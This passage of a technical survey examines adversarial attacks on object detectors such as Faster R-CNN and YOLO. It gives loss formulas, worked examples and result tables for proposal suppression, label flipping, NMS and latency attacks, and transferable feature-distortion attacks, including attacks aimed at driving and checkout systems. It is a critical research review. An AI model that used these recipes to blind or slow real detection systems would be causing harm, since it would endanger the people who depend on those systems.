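| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 63.5 | 63.2 | 16.8 | 52.7 | 37.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-152 | 64.8 | 64.6 | 17.3 | 55.5 | 41.4 |
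| R-FCN | 60.1 | 59.9 | – | 54.5 | 47.0 |

R-AP removed most of the detector's accuracy when the detector used the RPN that the perturbation was computed on, while random noise lowered accuracy by less than one point. The attack used no information about the second stage, so an attacker needs access only to the RPN and its backbone to cause this loss.

The results on unseen detectors are much weaker. The best single perturbation against R-FCN, from the ResNet-101 RPN, lowered its AP50 to 52.0%. Combining five perturbations lowered it to 47.0%, still more than three-quarters of the original accuracy. Combining also weakened the attack on each of the five source detectors, since it applied that detector's own perturbation at half strength plus four computed for other networks. R-AP depends heavily on a network's weights, which can differ completely between detectors with the same RPN design.

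Chow and colleagues confirmed both findings independently. In their test on PASCAL VOC, R-AP reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 67.4% to 4.8%. The same perturbed images barely affected one-stage detectors: one version of YOLOv3 fell from 83.4% to 81.8%, and the smaller of two SSD models from 76.1% to 75.8%. Perturbations computed at 600 × 600 pixels lost most of their effect at 500 × 500, where mAP was 57.0%, and at 800 × 800, where it was 50.1%. Clean images of those sizes gave an mAP of about 68%.

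### Raising false proposals

Because the RPN selects proposals by rank, an attacker can also raise the scores of background boxes without changing the pedestrian's score. Li, Bian and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*, combined this with the R-AP approach. They changed only small patches of background some distance from every object. This can work because an RPN prediction often depends on pixels outside the object.

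The attack has three losses. The first makes true proposals look like background, the second pushes their offsets away from the correct values, and the third raises the objectness of boxes that overlap the patches but no object. On 2,000 COCO images, the VGG-16 Faster R-CNN had a clean AP50 of 62.4%. Each loss alone reduced this to about 51%, and all three together reduced it to 41.9%. The ResNet-152 version fell further, from 70.0% to 36.8%. Raising false proposals did about as much damage to the VGG-16 model as suppressing true ones, but it is unclear from AP50 whether the false boxes displaced true ones from the 300 proposals or became false detections.

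Li and colleagues conclude that shape attacks are less effective on two-stage detectors because the RoI head later corrects the boxes. The head may correct some boxes, but the two-stage detectors had no visible advantage in their tests. The shape loss alone lowered AP50 by an average of 29% of its clean value on five two-stage detectors and 30% on eight one-stage detectors, even though the attack had a stricter PSNR limit on the two-stage models.

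Universal perturbations can also target the RPN. *G-UAP* (2019) computed one that makes the RPN mistake objects for background. In experiments on three detectors, the perturbation reduced accuracy and transferred to some extent.

### TransRPN: from outputs to features

Three years after R-AP, several of the same researchers returned to the problem of transfer. Li, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *TransRPN*, reasoned that losses on the RPN's final scores and boxes overfit to one network. Their new loss ignores these outputs and targets the feature maps that lead to them:

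L_feature = (1/k) Σᵢ (fᵢ · fᵢ′) / (‖fᵢ‖ ‖fᵢ′‖)

Here fᵢ is a feature map of the clean image, treated as one long list of numbers, and fᵢ′ is the same map for the perturbed image. Each term is the cosine similarity of the two, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Minimising the loss makes the perturbed image's feature maps as different as possible from the originals, and the attacker can do this without knowing where the objects are.

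The attack uses three feature maps (k = 3) and takes up to 20 steps. Each step moves every pixel value by 1 in the direction of a running total of past gradients. This technique, called momentum, stops the attack from changing direction at every step. The budget is ε = 15, and since every value can move by the full amount, the average change can be more than twice the maximum for R-AP on a 640 × 480 image. Some of the improvement over the 2018 results probably comes from this larger change.

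On 1,000 COCO images, the perturbation computed on the VGG-16 RPN reduced all four Faster R-CNN models to an AP50 of 4% or less. It also worked on five one-stage detectors that contain no RPN. YOLOv3, for example, fell from 40% to 5%, and an SSD with a ResNet-50 backbone from 42% to 16%. Perturbations computed on the three ResNet RPNs transferred almost as well to other Faster R-CNNs but less well to one-stage detectors, leaving YOLOv3 at 17–19%. Random noise with the same budget lowered each detector's AP50 by one to three points.

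Li and colleagues also compared the feature loss with updated versions of the R-AP losses at the same budget. The table gives AP50 in percent for perturbations computed on the VGG-16 RPN.

| Target | Clean | Objectness loss | Shape loss | Feature loss | Feature + objectness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 (source) | 47 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 58 | 36 | 22 | 2 | 8 |
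| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-152 | 63 | 43 | 32 | 4 | 11 |
| SSD, VGG-16 | 41 | 34 | 29 | 6 | 14 |
| SSD, ResNet-50 | 42 | 39 | 36 | 16 | 27 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 40 | 34 | 27 | 5 | 15 |

All the losses caused the source detector to fail, but only the feature loss transferred well. Adding the objectness loss reduced transfer to every other detector, presumably because part of the limited budget then went into changes that affect only one RPN.

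The perturbations also remained more effective than R-AP's when the images were altered. Shrinking the images to as little as three-quarters of their size and padding them restored only a little accuracy. Heavy JPEG compression also helped little, and with VGG-16 as the source, every detector's accuracy stayed below 25%.

The paper's last test is on Detectron2, a code library published by Facebook that the paper calls a "real-world API". The researchers ran the library's Mask R-CNN and treated its detections on the clean images as the correct answers. The model reproduced none of them on the perturbed images. This is further evidence of transfer, but attacking a downloaded model is easier than attacking a commercial service, which may resize, compress or filter the images it receives.

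### Is the RPN a single point of failure?

Faster R-CNN depends structurally on its region proposal network (RPN), since it loses any object without a usable proposal. But R-AP does not show that lost proposals caused the collapse in accuracy. The RPN and the RoI head read the same backbone features. A perturbation computed to disrupt the RPN changes those features, so the head receives damaged input even for proposals that survive. Every R-AP run left some positive proposals, and the head may have misclassified some of them.

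One could separate the effect of perturbed features from that of perturbed proposals by giving the head the perturbed features with the proposals from the clean image, and then the reverse. Ren and colleagues swapped proposals in a similar way in their ablations on clean images. The papers on R-AP and TransRPN report no such test.

The TransRPN results suggest that the attack transfers because of a weakness in the backbone. With VGG-16, the three feature maps it attacks are the outputs of backbone convolutional layers 3-3, 4-3 and 5-3. It doesn't target the RPN's own prediction layers. Li and colleagues explain the transfer to SSD and YOLO by the resemblance between an RPN and a one-stage detector, but their comparison of losses fits better with a weakness in features that many image networks share. If the RPN's prediction layers were the common weakness, the objectness and shape losses should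 have transferred best.

When Chow and colleagues compared attacks on the same Faster R-CNN, DAG, which targets the class scores that the head assigns to proposals, lowered mAP further than R-AP, which targets the RPN. DAG reduced mAP to 3.6%, compared with 4.8% for R-AP, using perturbations about a fifth as large in Euclidean length. However, DAG took twice as long, and it first loosens the RPN's NMS so that more proposals remain to attack. TOG, their own attack on all the loss terms at once, reduced mAP to 2.6% in 10 steps, but with larger perturbations than either.

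Visible patches produce similar results. Na, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, trained patches to hide snacks and fruit from detectors of the kind used in automated checkouts. Against Faster R-CNN, patches that lowered class scores worked better than patches that lowered objectness, while the opposite was true for the one-stage YOLOv5. Lowering both worked best on both detectors. The researchers suggest that lowering objectness is not enough to hide an object from Faster R-CNN because the head analyses each region again. Selection by rank may also contribute, since a patch can lower a proposal's score without pushing it out of the top 300.

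Two recent attacks target both stages. *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (2024) makes objects vanish by attacking the RPN's objectness loss and the head's class loss together, because the head has its own background class. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) optimises the outline of a shape seen by an infrared camera and suppresses the outputs of both stages. This reduced Faster R-CNN's AP from 1.0 to 0.21. The AP of RetinaNet, a one-stage detector with no RPN, fell from 1.0 to 0.30, so the RPN is unlikely to explain most of the drop.

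Defenders also have reason to protect more than the proposals. *AdROD* (2026), a defence against patches in autonomous driving, adjusts weights in the backbone, feature pyramid and RoI head of Faster R-CNN as well as in the RPN. *Towards Robust Object Detection* (2024) looks for backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training, by measuring how far the RPN and the head disagree. A backdoor in the head alone can leave the RPN's proposals correct and so produce a clear mismatch. The same check would be less reliable against adversarial perturbations, because a change to the shared features can cause matching errors in both stages.

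## Attacks on the classifier, the box refinement and the final filtering

Attacks have also targeted the steps after the RPN: the head's classification and box refinement, and the final NMS. The evidence on Faster R-CNN is strongest for attacks on the classifier. Researchers have tested most attacks on the final NMS only on one-stage detectors.

### Dense Adversary Generation

Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), which lowered Faster R-CNN's accuracy slightly further than R-AP in Chow and colleagues' comparison, makes the head mislabel proposals. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, designed it for networks that classify many parts of an image separately. In segmentation the parts are pixels, and in Faster R-CNN they are region proposals. The attack has five steps:

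1. The attacker runs the detector on the clean image and keeps every proposal that has an IoU above 0.1 with a true object and a score above 0.1 for that object's class. These proposals are the targets, and they stay fixed for the rest of the attack.
2. The attacker picks a random wrong label for each class. Every proposal on a dog might get the label "boat", for example.
3. The network classifies the targets on the current image. Those whose top class is still the true one form the active set.
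4. The attacker changes the pixels to lower the true-class scores of the active targets and raise the scores of their assigned wrong classes.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the active set is empty or the attack has run for 150 iterations.

The loss is a sum of score differences over the targets:

L = Σₙ [f(x, tₙ, lₙ) − f(x, tₙ, lₙ′)]

Here f(x, t, c) is the head's raw score for class c on proposal t, before the softmax function turns scores into probabilities. The true class of target n is lₙ, and the assigned wrong class is lₙ′. Each step uses the gradient over the active set A only, scaled so that no pixel value changes by more than 0.5:

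r = Σ_{n∈A} [∇ₓf(x, tₙ, lₙ′) − ∇ₓf(x, tₙ, lₙ)]

x ← x + 0.5 · r / ‖r‖∞

In this example, an image contains a dog and a car, and the attacker assigns "boat" to dogs and "sheep" to cars. The scores in the table are invented.

| Proposal | Scores before the step | Active? | Scores after the step | Still active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, on the dog | dog 6.0, boat 1.0 | yes | dog 5.2, boat 1.9 | yes |
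| 2, on the dog | cat 4.0, dog 3.0, boat 2.0 | no | cat 3.8, dog 2.7, boat 2.4 | no |
| 3, on the car | car 5.0, sheep 3.0 | yes | car 3.9, sheep 4.1 | no |

The network already classifies proposal 2 as a cat, so the proposal is inactive from the start, even though its assigned label was "boat". The loss over the two active proposals is (6 − 1) + (5 − 3) = 7.

Suppose that raising one pixel value by 1 would raise proposal 1's boat score by 0.02 and lower its dog score by 0.03, which adds 0.05 to r. On proposal 3, the same change would raise the sheep score by 0.01 and the car score by 0.02, which adds −0.01. The total for this pixel value is 0.04. If the largest entry of r is 0.10, the attacker multiplies every entry by 5, so this pixel value goes up by 0.2. After the step, the loss on the two proposals is 3.3 − 0.2 = 3.1. Proposal 3 now has a higher score for sheep than for car, so it leaves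 the active set and the next iteration works on proposal 1 alone. If a later step caused proposal 3 to be classified as a car again, it would rejoin the set.

The gradient of R-AP's objectness loss almost vanishes on the network's most confident proposals. DAG avoids this by using raw scores, so a confident proposal counts as much as a less confident one for as long as it stays active.

DAG has no budget ε, but its step size and iteration limit together cap the change at 75 brightness levels. Most runs end much earlier. The attack on the VGG-16 model took 41 iterations on average, which allows a change of at most about 21 levels. The typical change was much smaller, with a root-mean-square of about 0.4 levels per pixel. Fewer than 1% of images still had active targets when the attack reached its limit.

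### Proposals that change with the image

DAG guarantees errors only on the proposals it attacks, which come from the clean image. When the detector receives the perturbed image, its RPN computes a new set of proposals. Some of these may lie a few pixels away from any of the old ones, and Xie and colleagues found that the head may still classify them correctly. An attack on a one-stage detector with fixed anchors doesn't have this problem, because the detector uses the same anchors on every image.

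They solve this by attacking so many proposals that any new box will have a close neighbour among them. They raise the threshold of the RPN's NMS from 0.70 to 0.90, which increases the average number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000. For boxes 128 pixels wide, NMS at 0.70 deletes any same-sized neighbour less than about 23 pixels to the side, while at 0.90 it deletes only those within about 7 pixels.

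Changing the threshold is not enough, because the standard detector passes only its 300 top-ranked proposals to the head. *Pick-Object-Attack* (Mohamad Nezami, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2020) points out that DAG also raises this cap to 3,000. The attacker needs the changed threshold and the higher cap only while computing the perturbation.

To measure the effect of proposal density, Xie and colleagues computed perturbations on a model with the ZF backbone at several NMS thresholds. Higher thresholds, which keep more proposals, led to lower mAP both on that model and on a second ZF model trained on more images. The denser sets also needed more iterations. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) describes the same difficulty and also addresses it by sampling proposals densely.

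DAG almost disabled all four Faster R-CNN models that Xie and colleagues attacked with the dense setting. The scores are mAP in percent on the 4,952 PASCAL VOC 2007 test images.

| Backbone and training images | Clean | DAG | DAG perturbation, permuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZF, VOC 2007 | 58.70 | 3.61 | 58.33 |
| ZF, VOC 2007 and 2012 | 61.07 | 1.95 | 60.94 |
| VGG-16, VOC 2007 | 69.14 | 5.92 | 68.68 |
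| VGG-16, VOC 2007 and 2012 | 72.07 | 3.36 | 71.97 |

For the last column, they shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation before adding it to the image. Shuffling keeps every value, and therefore the overall size of the change, but destroys the pattern. The shuffled perturbations lowered mAP by less than half a point, so the damage comes from the arrangement of the changes. The arrangement is also specific to the network, so the perturbations do much less harm to detectors with a different backbone.

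Xie and colleagues also conclude that models trained on more data are often more sensitive to the attack. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from two pairs of models that all score below 6% under attack.

### Raising the class loss or the box loss

DAG uses its own loss, but an attacker can also raise the losses used to train the detector. *Segment and Complete* (2021), a paper on defending detectors against adversarial patches, attacks Faster R-CNN by maximising the sum of its four training losses. Raising each of the two RoI head losses leads to a different kind of error.

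Suppose the head gives a proposal on a dog a probability of 0.90 for "dog", which makes the classification loss 0.11. An attack that pushes this probability down to 0.05 raises the loss to 3.0. The loss doesn't depend on how the other 0.95 is divided among the remaining classes. If most of it goes to "background", the detector misses the dog, and if most of it goes to "cat", the detector mislabels the dog. On proposals that contain only background, the true class is "background", and raising the loss creates false objects. An attacker who wants a specific one of these outcomes has to specify the class whose probability should rise, as DAG does.

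An attack on the box loss distorts the predicted box without changing its class. To bring the IoU of an accurate box below 0.5, the attacker has to shift it sideways by more than a third of its width, double its width, or enlarge both its sides by about 41%. These changes correspond to errors in the head's outputs of about 0.33 in t_x, 0.69 in t_w, or 0.35 in both t_w and t_h.

The class score is computed from the proposal, so it doesn't fall when the corrected box lands in the wrong place. If no other box covers the object well, the detector misses the object and also reports a confident false positive, which can lower average precision (AP) more than a miss alone. Suppose a detector finds all four dogs in a test set, for an AP of 1. If an attack removes two of the detections, the other two are still correct and AP is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. If an attack instead displaces the two boxes with the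 highest scores, the correct detections rank third and fourth, and AP is (1/3 + 2/4)/4 = 0.21.

A perturbation computed to raise either the classification loss or the localisation loss will usually affect the other as well, because the head of Faster R-CNN performs both tasks on shared features. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019) describes a similar structure in one-stage detectors, with the two tasks on top of a shared base network. Many attacks combine the two losses. The camouflage attack lowers the score of the true class or raises that of a chosen one, while pushing the head's offsets towards a distorted shape and a shifted centre. When PGD raises such a sum, each pixel moves in the direction set by the loss with the larger gradient there.

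### Attacking one kind of object

DAG corrupts everything in the image, which a user would soon notice. Mohamad Nezami and colleagues designed the Pick-Object Attack to change the labels of one kind of object, such as all the sheep in a picture, and leave the other detections unchanged.

The attack first runs the detector on the clean image and builds a mask covering all boxes with the chosen label. Only pixels in this mask may change. For an untargeted attack, the attacker raises −Σ log p over the boxes that carry the label, where p is the probability of the chosen class, until no detected box has that label. For a targeted attack, the attacker picks a new class and lowers −Σ log q, where q is its probability. The attack reruns the detector after every change, so new proposals enter the loss as they appear. Rerunning the detector is an alternative to DAG's dense sampling and works with the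 normal cap on proposals.

Mohamad Nezami and colleagues attacked a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 backbone and 1,600 classes, which others had used as the first stage of an image-captioning system. They ran the attack on 1,000 images for up to 60 iterations each, with ten random target classes per image in the targeted version. They also adapted DAG's approach into an attack on all objects, with up to 120 iterations. The last column gives mAP outside the mask, counting the detections on the clean image as correct. For the attack on all objects, mAP covers the whole image.

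| Attack | Success (%) | mAP of other objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, most confident object | 98.4 | 95.5 |
| Untargeted, most frequent object | 95.3 | 94.2 |
| Targeted, most confident object | 77.0 | 92.0 |
| Targeted, most frequent object | 89.9 | 86.1 |
| All objects | 79.8 | 0.3 |

In the weakest row, 1,750 of the 2,303 failed attempts failed only because no detected box overlapped the mask any longer, which left the attack with no box to relabel. An attacker who only wanted to hide the object would count these as successes. Without these failures, the success rate is 93.3%.

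The targeted results are also weaker than they look, because the new class had an average confidence of only about 25%. A system that discards detections below 50% would drop many of the false labels, though the original class disappears either way.

The relabelled objects also affected the captions. In one image, the attack made the detector label a sheep as a cat, and the captioning system then described a cat lying in the grass. Over 100 images, captions changed much less when the attack was restricted to one kind of object than when it covered all of them, so someone reading the captions would have less reason to suspect anything.

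### Attacks on the final NMS

An attacker can defeat NMS by making the boxes too small to overlap. Two boxes 100 pixels wide with centres 16 pixels apart have an IoU of 0.72, and NMS removes one. If both shrink to a width of 10 pixels around the same centres, they no longer overlap and both survive.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, turned this into an attack that fills the output with false detections. They compared three losses, including one that directly lowers the IoU of every pair of boxes. The simplest worked best and ran fastest:

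L = mean over boxes of [(s − 1)² + (wh / WH)²]

Here s is the box's confidence score, w and h are its width and height, and W and H are the width and height of the image. The first term keeps the box above the confidence threshold, and the second shrinks it. The mean covers only boxes of the classes the attacker chooses.

On YOLOv3, which produces 10,647 candidate boxes per image, at least 90% of detections were false at every attack strength, and up to 99.9% were false at high strength. The mAP was between 45% and 59% before the attack and fell to at most 17.8%, and to zero for all but the weakest attacks. Changing the NMS threshold made little difference. Soft-NMS, a variant that lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, failed as well. These figures come from small samples of 10 to 100 images.

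ShiftAttack exploits NMS in the opposite way, by making it delete the good box. According to Winter and colleagues, it raises the confidence of predictions that fit their object poorly until they replace the better ones. Suppose a pedestrian is 100 pixels wide, and two predicted boxes are 10 and 40 pixels too far right. The first has an IoU of 0.82 with the pedestrian and the second only 0.43. Their IoU with each other is 0.54. If the attack gives the second box the higher score, NMS with a threshold of 0.5 deletes the first and keeps the second, which fits too poorly to count as a detection.

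None of these results is on Faster R-CNN. Wang and colleagues tested Daedalus on YOLOv3, SSD and RetinaNet, all one-stage detectors, even though Faster R-CNN was the third most common model in their count of 1,696 detection projects on GitHub. Winter and colleagues list ShiftAttack's targets as YOLO, RetinaNet, anchor-free and transformer-based detectors, and a mixed group that includes the two-stage Libra R-CNN and two one-stage models.

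Both methods should carry over in principle, since Faster R-CNN also ends with NMS and the gradients of its final scores and offsets reach the pixels. However, a Daedalus-style attack would have fewer boxes to exploit, because the head refines 300 proposals and the original detector can therefore report at most 300 boxes of any one class. This cap would hardly hinder ShiftAttack, which needs only one badly placed box per object.

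### Slowing the detector down

Having many surviving boxes also slows NMS down. If NMS receives n boxes and deletes none, it compares the first with n − 1 others, the second with n − 2 and so on, making n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. That is about 3,200 for 80 boxes and about 184 million for 19,200. The worst case is therefore quadratic, not factorial as Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) state in *Phantom Sponges*.

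The attack computes one universal perturbation that shrinks the boxes and raises the confidence of as many as possible above the threshold. A third loss term preserves the original detections, so that the slowdown is less obvious. In a video test without this term, YOLOv5's time per frame rose from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds.

Xia, Gao and Shi, in *Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems*, compared Phantom Sponges with their own attack, Groundswell. Groundswell protects the original detections by leaving a band across the middle of the image unchanged, since most objects in driving scenes appear there. The table shows results for both attacks at full strength, without protection for the original objects, and for one run of Groundswell with a wide protected band.

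| Detector and input | Boxes compared in NMS | NMS time (ms) | Total time (ms) | Original objects still found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s, clean | 101 | 1.7 | 15.2 | 100 |
| YOLOv5s, Phantom Sponges | 18,900 | 26.2 | 39.8 | 18 |
| YOLOv5s, Groundswell | 19,000 | 30.7 | 41.4 | 18 |
| YOLOv5s, Groundswell with wide band | 13,000 | 11.6 | 24.0 | 64 |
| YOLOv8s, clean | 52 | 1.5 | 12.8 | 100 |
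| YOLOv8s, Groundswell | 6,400 | 5.2 | 18.2 | 21 |
| YOLOv11s, clean | 50 | 1.6 | 15.3 | 100 |
| YOLOv11s, Groundswell | 7,500 | 6.4 | 20.9 | 9 |

The newer YOLO versions slow down much less because far fewer boxes reach NMS. On YOLOv8s, the attack increased the number of boxes more than a hundredfold but the total time by less than half. *Overload* (2023) explains that small numbers of boxes add little time because, below a certain count, fixed overheads dominate the running time of NMS.

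Shapira and colleagues tested only YOLO models and assume that other detectors with NMS are also vulnerable. This is doubtful for Faster R-CNN. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, distinguish limits on the input to a computationally intensive stage from limits on its output. Only an input limit bounds the stage's running time, and the cap of 300 proposals is an input limit for the RoI head. About 2,000 proposals survive the RPN's NMS on an ordinary image, so the head already processes the maximum of 300 without an attack.

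The cap on proposals also limits how many boxes reach the final NMS. The head's class probabilities for a proposal add up to 1, so at most three classes can exceed the confidence threshold of 0.25 that Shapira and colleagues used. With 300 proposals, that allows at most 900 boxes, compared with the 6,400 that slowed YOLOv8s by about 4 milliseconds. With the 1,000 proposals of the FPN version, the maximum is 3,000 boxes, and a lower threshold would let in more.

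The RPN's own NMS is more exposed. It receives thousands of boxes from every image, clean or attacked, and an attacker who made them overlap less would force more comparisons. Any slowdown would have to come mainly from this step. This is inferred from the design, since the measurements above are all on YOLO.

A cap has a drawback, as Shapira and colleagues note about limiting the number of boxes that enter NMS. If false boxes fill the available places, the detector stays fast but misses real objects.

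### Does the selection between the stages protect the detector?

Gradient-based attacks succeed against Faster R-CNN even though gradients cannot pass through its selection of proposals. DAG treats the proposals as constants and still reduces the mAP of the VGG-16 model to 5.9%. The Pick-Object Attack removes the chosen label in more than 95% of images with the standard cap in place. TOG and other PGD attacks on the training losses also bring the detector's mAP close to zero.

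Attacks on physical objects met the same obstacle. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), ShapeShifter, an attack that uses altered stop signs, had to deal with the non-differentiable pruning of proposals. *ShapeShifter* (2018) reports overcoming this and attacking Faster R-CNN by ordinary gradient descent.

The selection step does increase the computation an attack needs. DAG has to process ten times as many proposals, and the denser set takes more iterations. Xie and colleagues say that detectors are generally harder to attack than segmentation networks because they have many more possible targets. Their iteration counts support this in only one of two comparisons. The attack took 47 iterations on the smaller detector and 32 on the smaller segmentation network, but with VGG-16 as the backbone it took 41 on the detector and 54 on the segmentation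 network.

An attack that perturbs only the original 300 proposals may leave Faster R-CNN with a fair amount of its accuracy, because the head classifies the new proposals correctly. The detector would then seem robust only because the attack was incomplete. Before concluding that a two-stage detector resists an attack, one should check whether the attack sampled proposals densely or recomputed them at each step.

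## The shared backbone and transfer between detectors

Both stages of Faster R-CNN use the same backbone features, so a perturbation that corrupts them can spoil both the proposals and the classification. An attacker can also target the features directly, without dealing with the detector's selection steps. Detectors with very different heads often use the same kind of backbone, and many start from the same downloadable weights. A perturbation that ruins the features of one detector may therefore also ruin those of another.

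### A perturbation on its way through the detector

*DetectorDetective* (Vellaichamy, Hull and colleagues, 2022) presents a web tool that displays the internal maps of a Faster R-CNN with an FPN. A user picks a COCO photograph and compares its maps with those of a version perturbed by PGD. The paper works through three images on which the attack had different results.

In the first example, the detector finds a kite in the original image and many false objects in the sky of the perturbed version. The finest FPN map responds only to the kite in the original, but it responds at scattered points across the sky in the perturbed image. The RPN's objectness map responds to the sky as well. The error is already present in the features, and the head then labels boxes that contain no objects.

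In the second image, the detector still recognises a train but puts the box in the wrong place. The finest feature map looks almost the same, but the RPN's box offsets at the coarsest level form a tilted pattern instead of the original horizontal one. In the third image, the detector labels a bear as a dog but leaves the box where it was. The RPN's coarsest objectness map still marks one large central object, while its finest map responds less to the bear's nose.

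This comparison was made by eye on three selected images. The train example also compares a fine map from the backbone with a coarse one from the RPN, so the difference could have arisen in the backbone's coarser levels. The tool shows only the final boxes and labels for the RoI head. The kite image is good evidence that corrupted features can mislead both stages, but the other two images don't show where the error began.

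### Early attempts at transfer

Perturbations computed from a detector's outputs can be very specific to its weights. Winter and colleagues ran TOG, an attack that raises all the training losses at once, on the YOLOv3 implementation published with it, and mAP fell from 78.7% to 1.9%. On another implementation of YOLOv3, the same attack lowered mAP only from 75.8% to 59.5%.

DAG and R-AP also had limited effects on some detectors. R-FCN kept most of its accuracy under R-AP, and DAG perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN lowered SSD's mAP only from 76% to 64%, according to figures collected in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025).

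*Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* (2018) was an early attempt to improve transfer by attacking features. Its method, Unified and Efficient Adversary (UEA), trains a generator network to produce perturbed images, using one loss on the detector's class scores and another on its feature maps. A second network learns to distinguish the generator's images from real ones, which pushes the generator to keep its changes realistic. The trained generator needs no separate optimisation for each image, so the method is fast enough for video.

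In the figures that Yahn and colleagues collected, UEA reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN to 5% and that of SSD to 20%. UEA took 0.17 seconds per image on Faster R-CNN, compared with 8 seconds for DAG. But its largest pixel change was about 87 brightness levels, compared with about 6 for DAG, so much of its better transfer may come from the larger perturbation.

### How OSFD distorts features

Ding, Chen and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion* (2024), developed a feature attack that transfers well with a small budget. The attack, OSFD, maximises

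L = Σᵢ (1/Nᵢ) Σⱼ (Fᵢⱼ(T(x′)) − k · Fᵢⱼ(x))²

Here x is the clean image and x′ is the perturbed one. Fᵢⱼ is the j-th of the Nᵢ feature values that stage i of the backbone produces, T is a random transformation of the image, and k is 3.

The factor k determines the direction of the attack. Suppose k = 3 and a feature has a value of 4 on a dog. Its value in the perturbed image also starts at about 4, and the loss compares this with 3 × 4 = 12, giving a term of (4 − 12)² = 64. The attacker can increase the term by lowering the feature. At a value of 2, the term is 100. The initial gradient is 2 × (4 − 12) = −16. For a feature of 1, the gradient would be only a quarter as large, so the attack pushes hardest on the features that respond most strongly to the object. With k = 1 and no transformation, the difference would start near zero and give no clear direction.

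The random transformation has the opposite effect just outside the object. Suppose the clean feature beside the dog is 0.1, which becomes 0.3 after multiplication by k. If a small rotation moves the dog's edge onto this position and the feature there becomes 1, the term is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. Raising the feature to 2 increases the term to 2.89. The attack thus weakens the features on the object and strengthens those around its boundary. In Ding and colleagues' examples, the correct box disappears and false boxes often appear nearby.

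The transformation has three parts:

- **Rotation.** The attack turns the image by up to 7 degrees around a point near the centre of an object or of the whole image. This moves a point 100 pixels from the axis by at most 12 pixels, so an object still mostly overlaps its old position.
- **Resizing.** It enlarges the image by up to 10%, with a lower limit for small objects.
- **Blur.** It applies a Gaussian blur after the rotation or resizing.

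The loss uses no classes or boxes, but the attacker needs the objects' boxes to choose the rotation axis and the amount of resizing.

### What OSFD achieved

Ding and colleagues tested OSFD on 2,000 PASCAL VOC images with a budget of ε = 5 and 200 steps. They compared it with TOG and with several other feature attacks, including one that amounts to OSFD with k = 1. All the attacks used momentum. The comparison attacks also used an older transformation, random resizing and padding, to help them transfer.

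The table gives COCO-style mAP in percent for perturbations computed on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 backbone. The Mask R-CNN has a Swin transformer backbone.

| Detector | Backbone | Clean | TOG | Feature attack, k = 1 | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (source) | ResNet-101 | 62.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 58.4 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| YOLOF | ResNet-50 | 59.1 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 0.1 |
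| VFNet | ResNet-50 | 66.2 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 62.3 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| YOLOv3 | DarkNet-53 | 52.1 | 17.3 | 18.0 | 4.9 |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin | 65.6 | 25.4 | 32.0 | 7.7 |
| YOLOX | CSPDarknet | 71.7 | 33.6 | 35.2 | 14.4 |

Of the three attacks, OSFD transferred best to every detector. Under all three, the four target detectors with a ResNet-50 backbone lost much more accuracy than the three with other backbones, although none of the four has an RPN or a RoI head. Ding and colleagues conclude that similar backbones have similar weaknesses even when the rest of the detector differs.

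Attacking features is not enough by itself to improve transfer. With Faster R-CNN as the source, the k = 1 attack transferred slightly worse than TOG, which uses only the detector's training losses. TOG transferred far better in this test than in the YOLOv3 test by Winter and colleagues, probably because Ding and colleagues added momentum and random resizing.

Their other results separate the effects of the loss and the transformation. With the older transformation, changing k from 1 to 3 reduced the average mAP of the seven unseen detectors from 14.7% to 5.8%. The new transformation reduced it further to 3.9%. Without any transformation, the average was 19.5%, which made the attack weaker than any of the comparison attacks. Rotation was the most useful of the new transformation's three parts. The average rose to 6.2% when rotation was left out, but to less than 5% when resizing or blur was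 left out.

### The February 2026 benchmark

Winter and colleagues compared OSFD with attacks that use several surrogates at once. One is the Context-Aware Transfer Attack (CAA), designed to give objects a chosen wrong label (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2021, *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*). It uses information about which objects usually appear together, and in what relative sizes and positions. A detector is more likely to label a sheep as a boat if the rest of the scene also fits a boat.

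The other is EBAD, which repeatedly queries a victim model for its loss and uses that to adjust how much each surrogate contributes to the perturbation. The attacker therefore needs more than the boxes and scores an ordinary user would see. In the benchmark, both attacks used Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates, and EBAD's victim model was one of these two.

All seven detectors were trained on COCO and tested on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test images. The table shows the percentage of its clean mAP that each detector lost. CAA and EBAD ran at ε = 30, and the EBAD column uses YOLOv3 as the victim. The last three columns show OSFD computed on different sources.

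| Detector | Backbone | Clean mAP | CAA | EBAD | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | DarkNet-53 | 75.8 | 92.1 | 74.5 | 91.3 | 70.4 | 67.3 |
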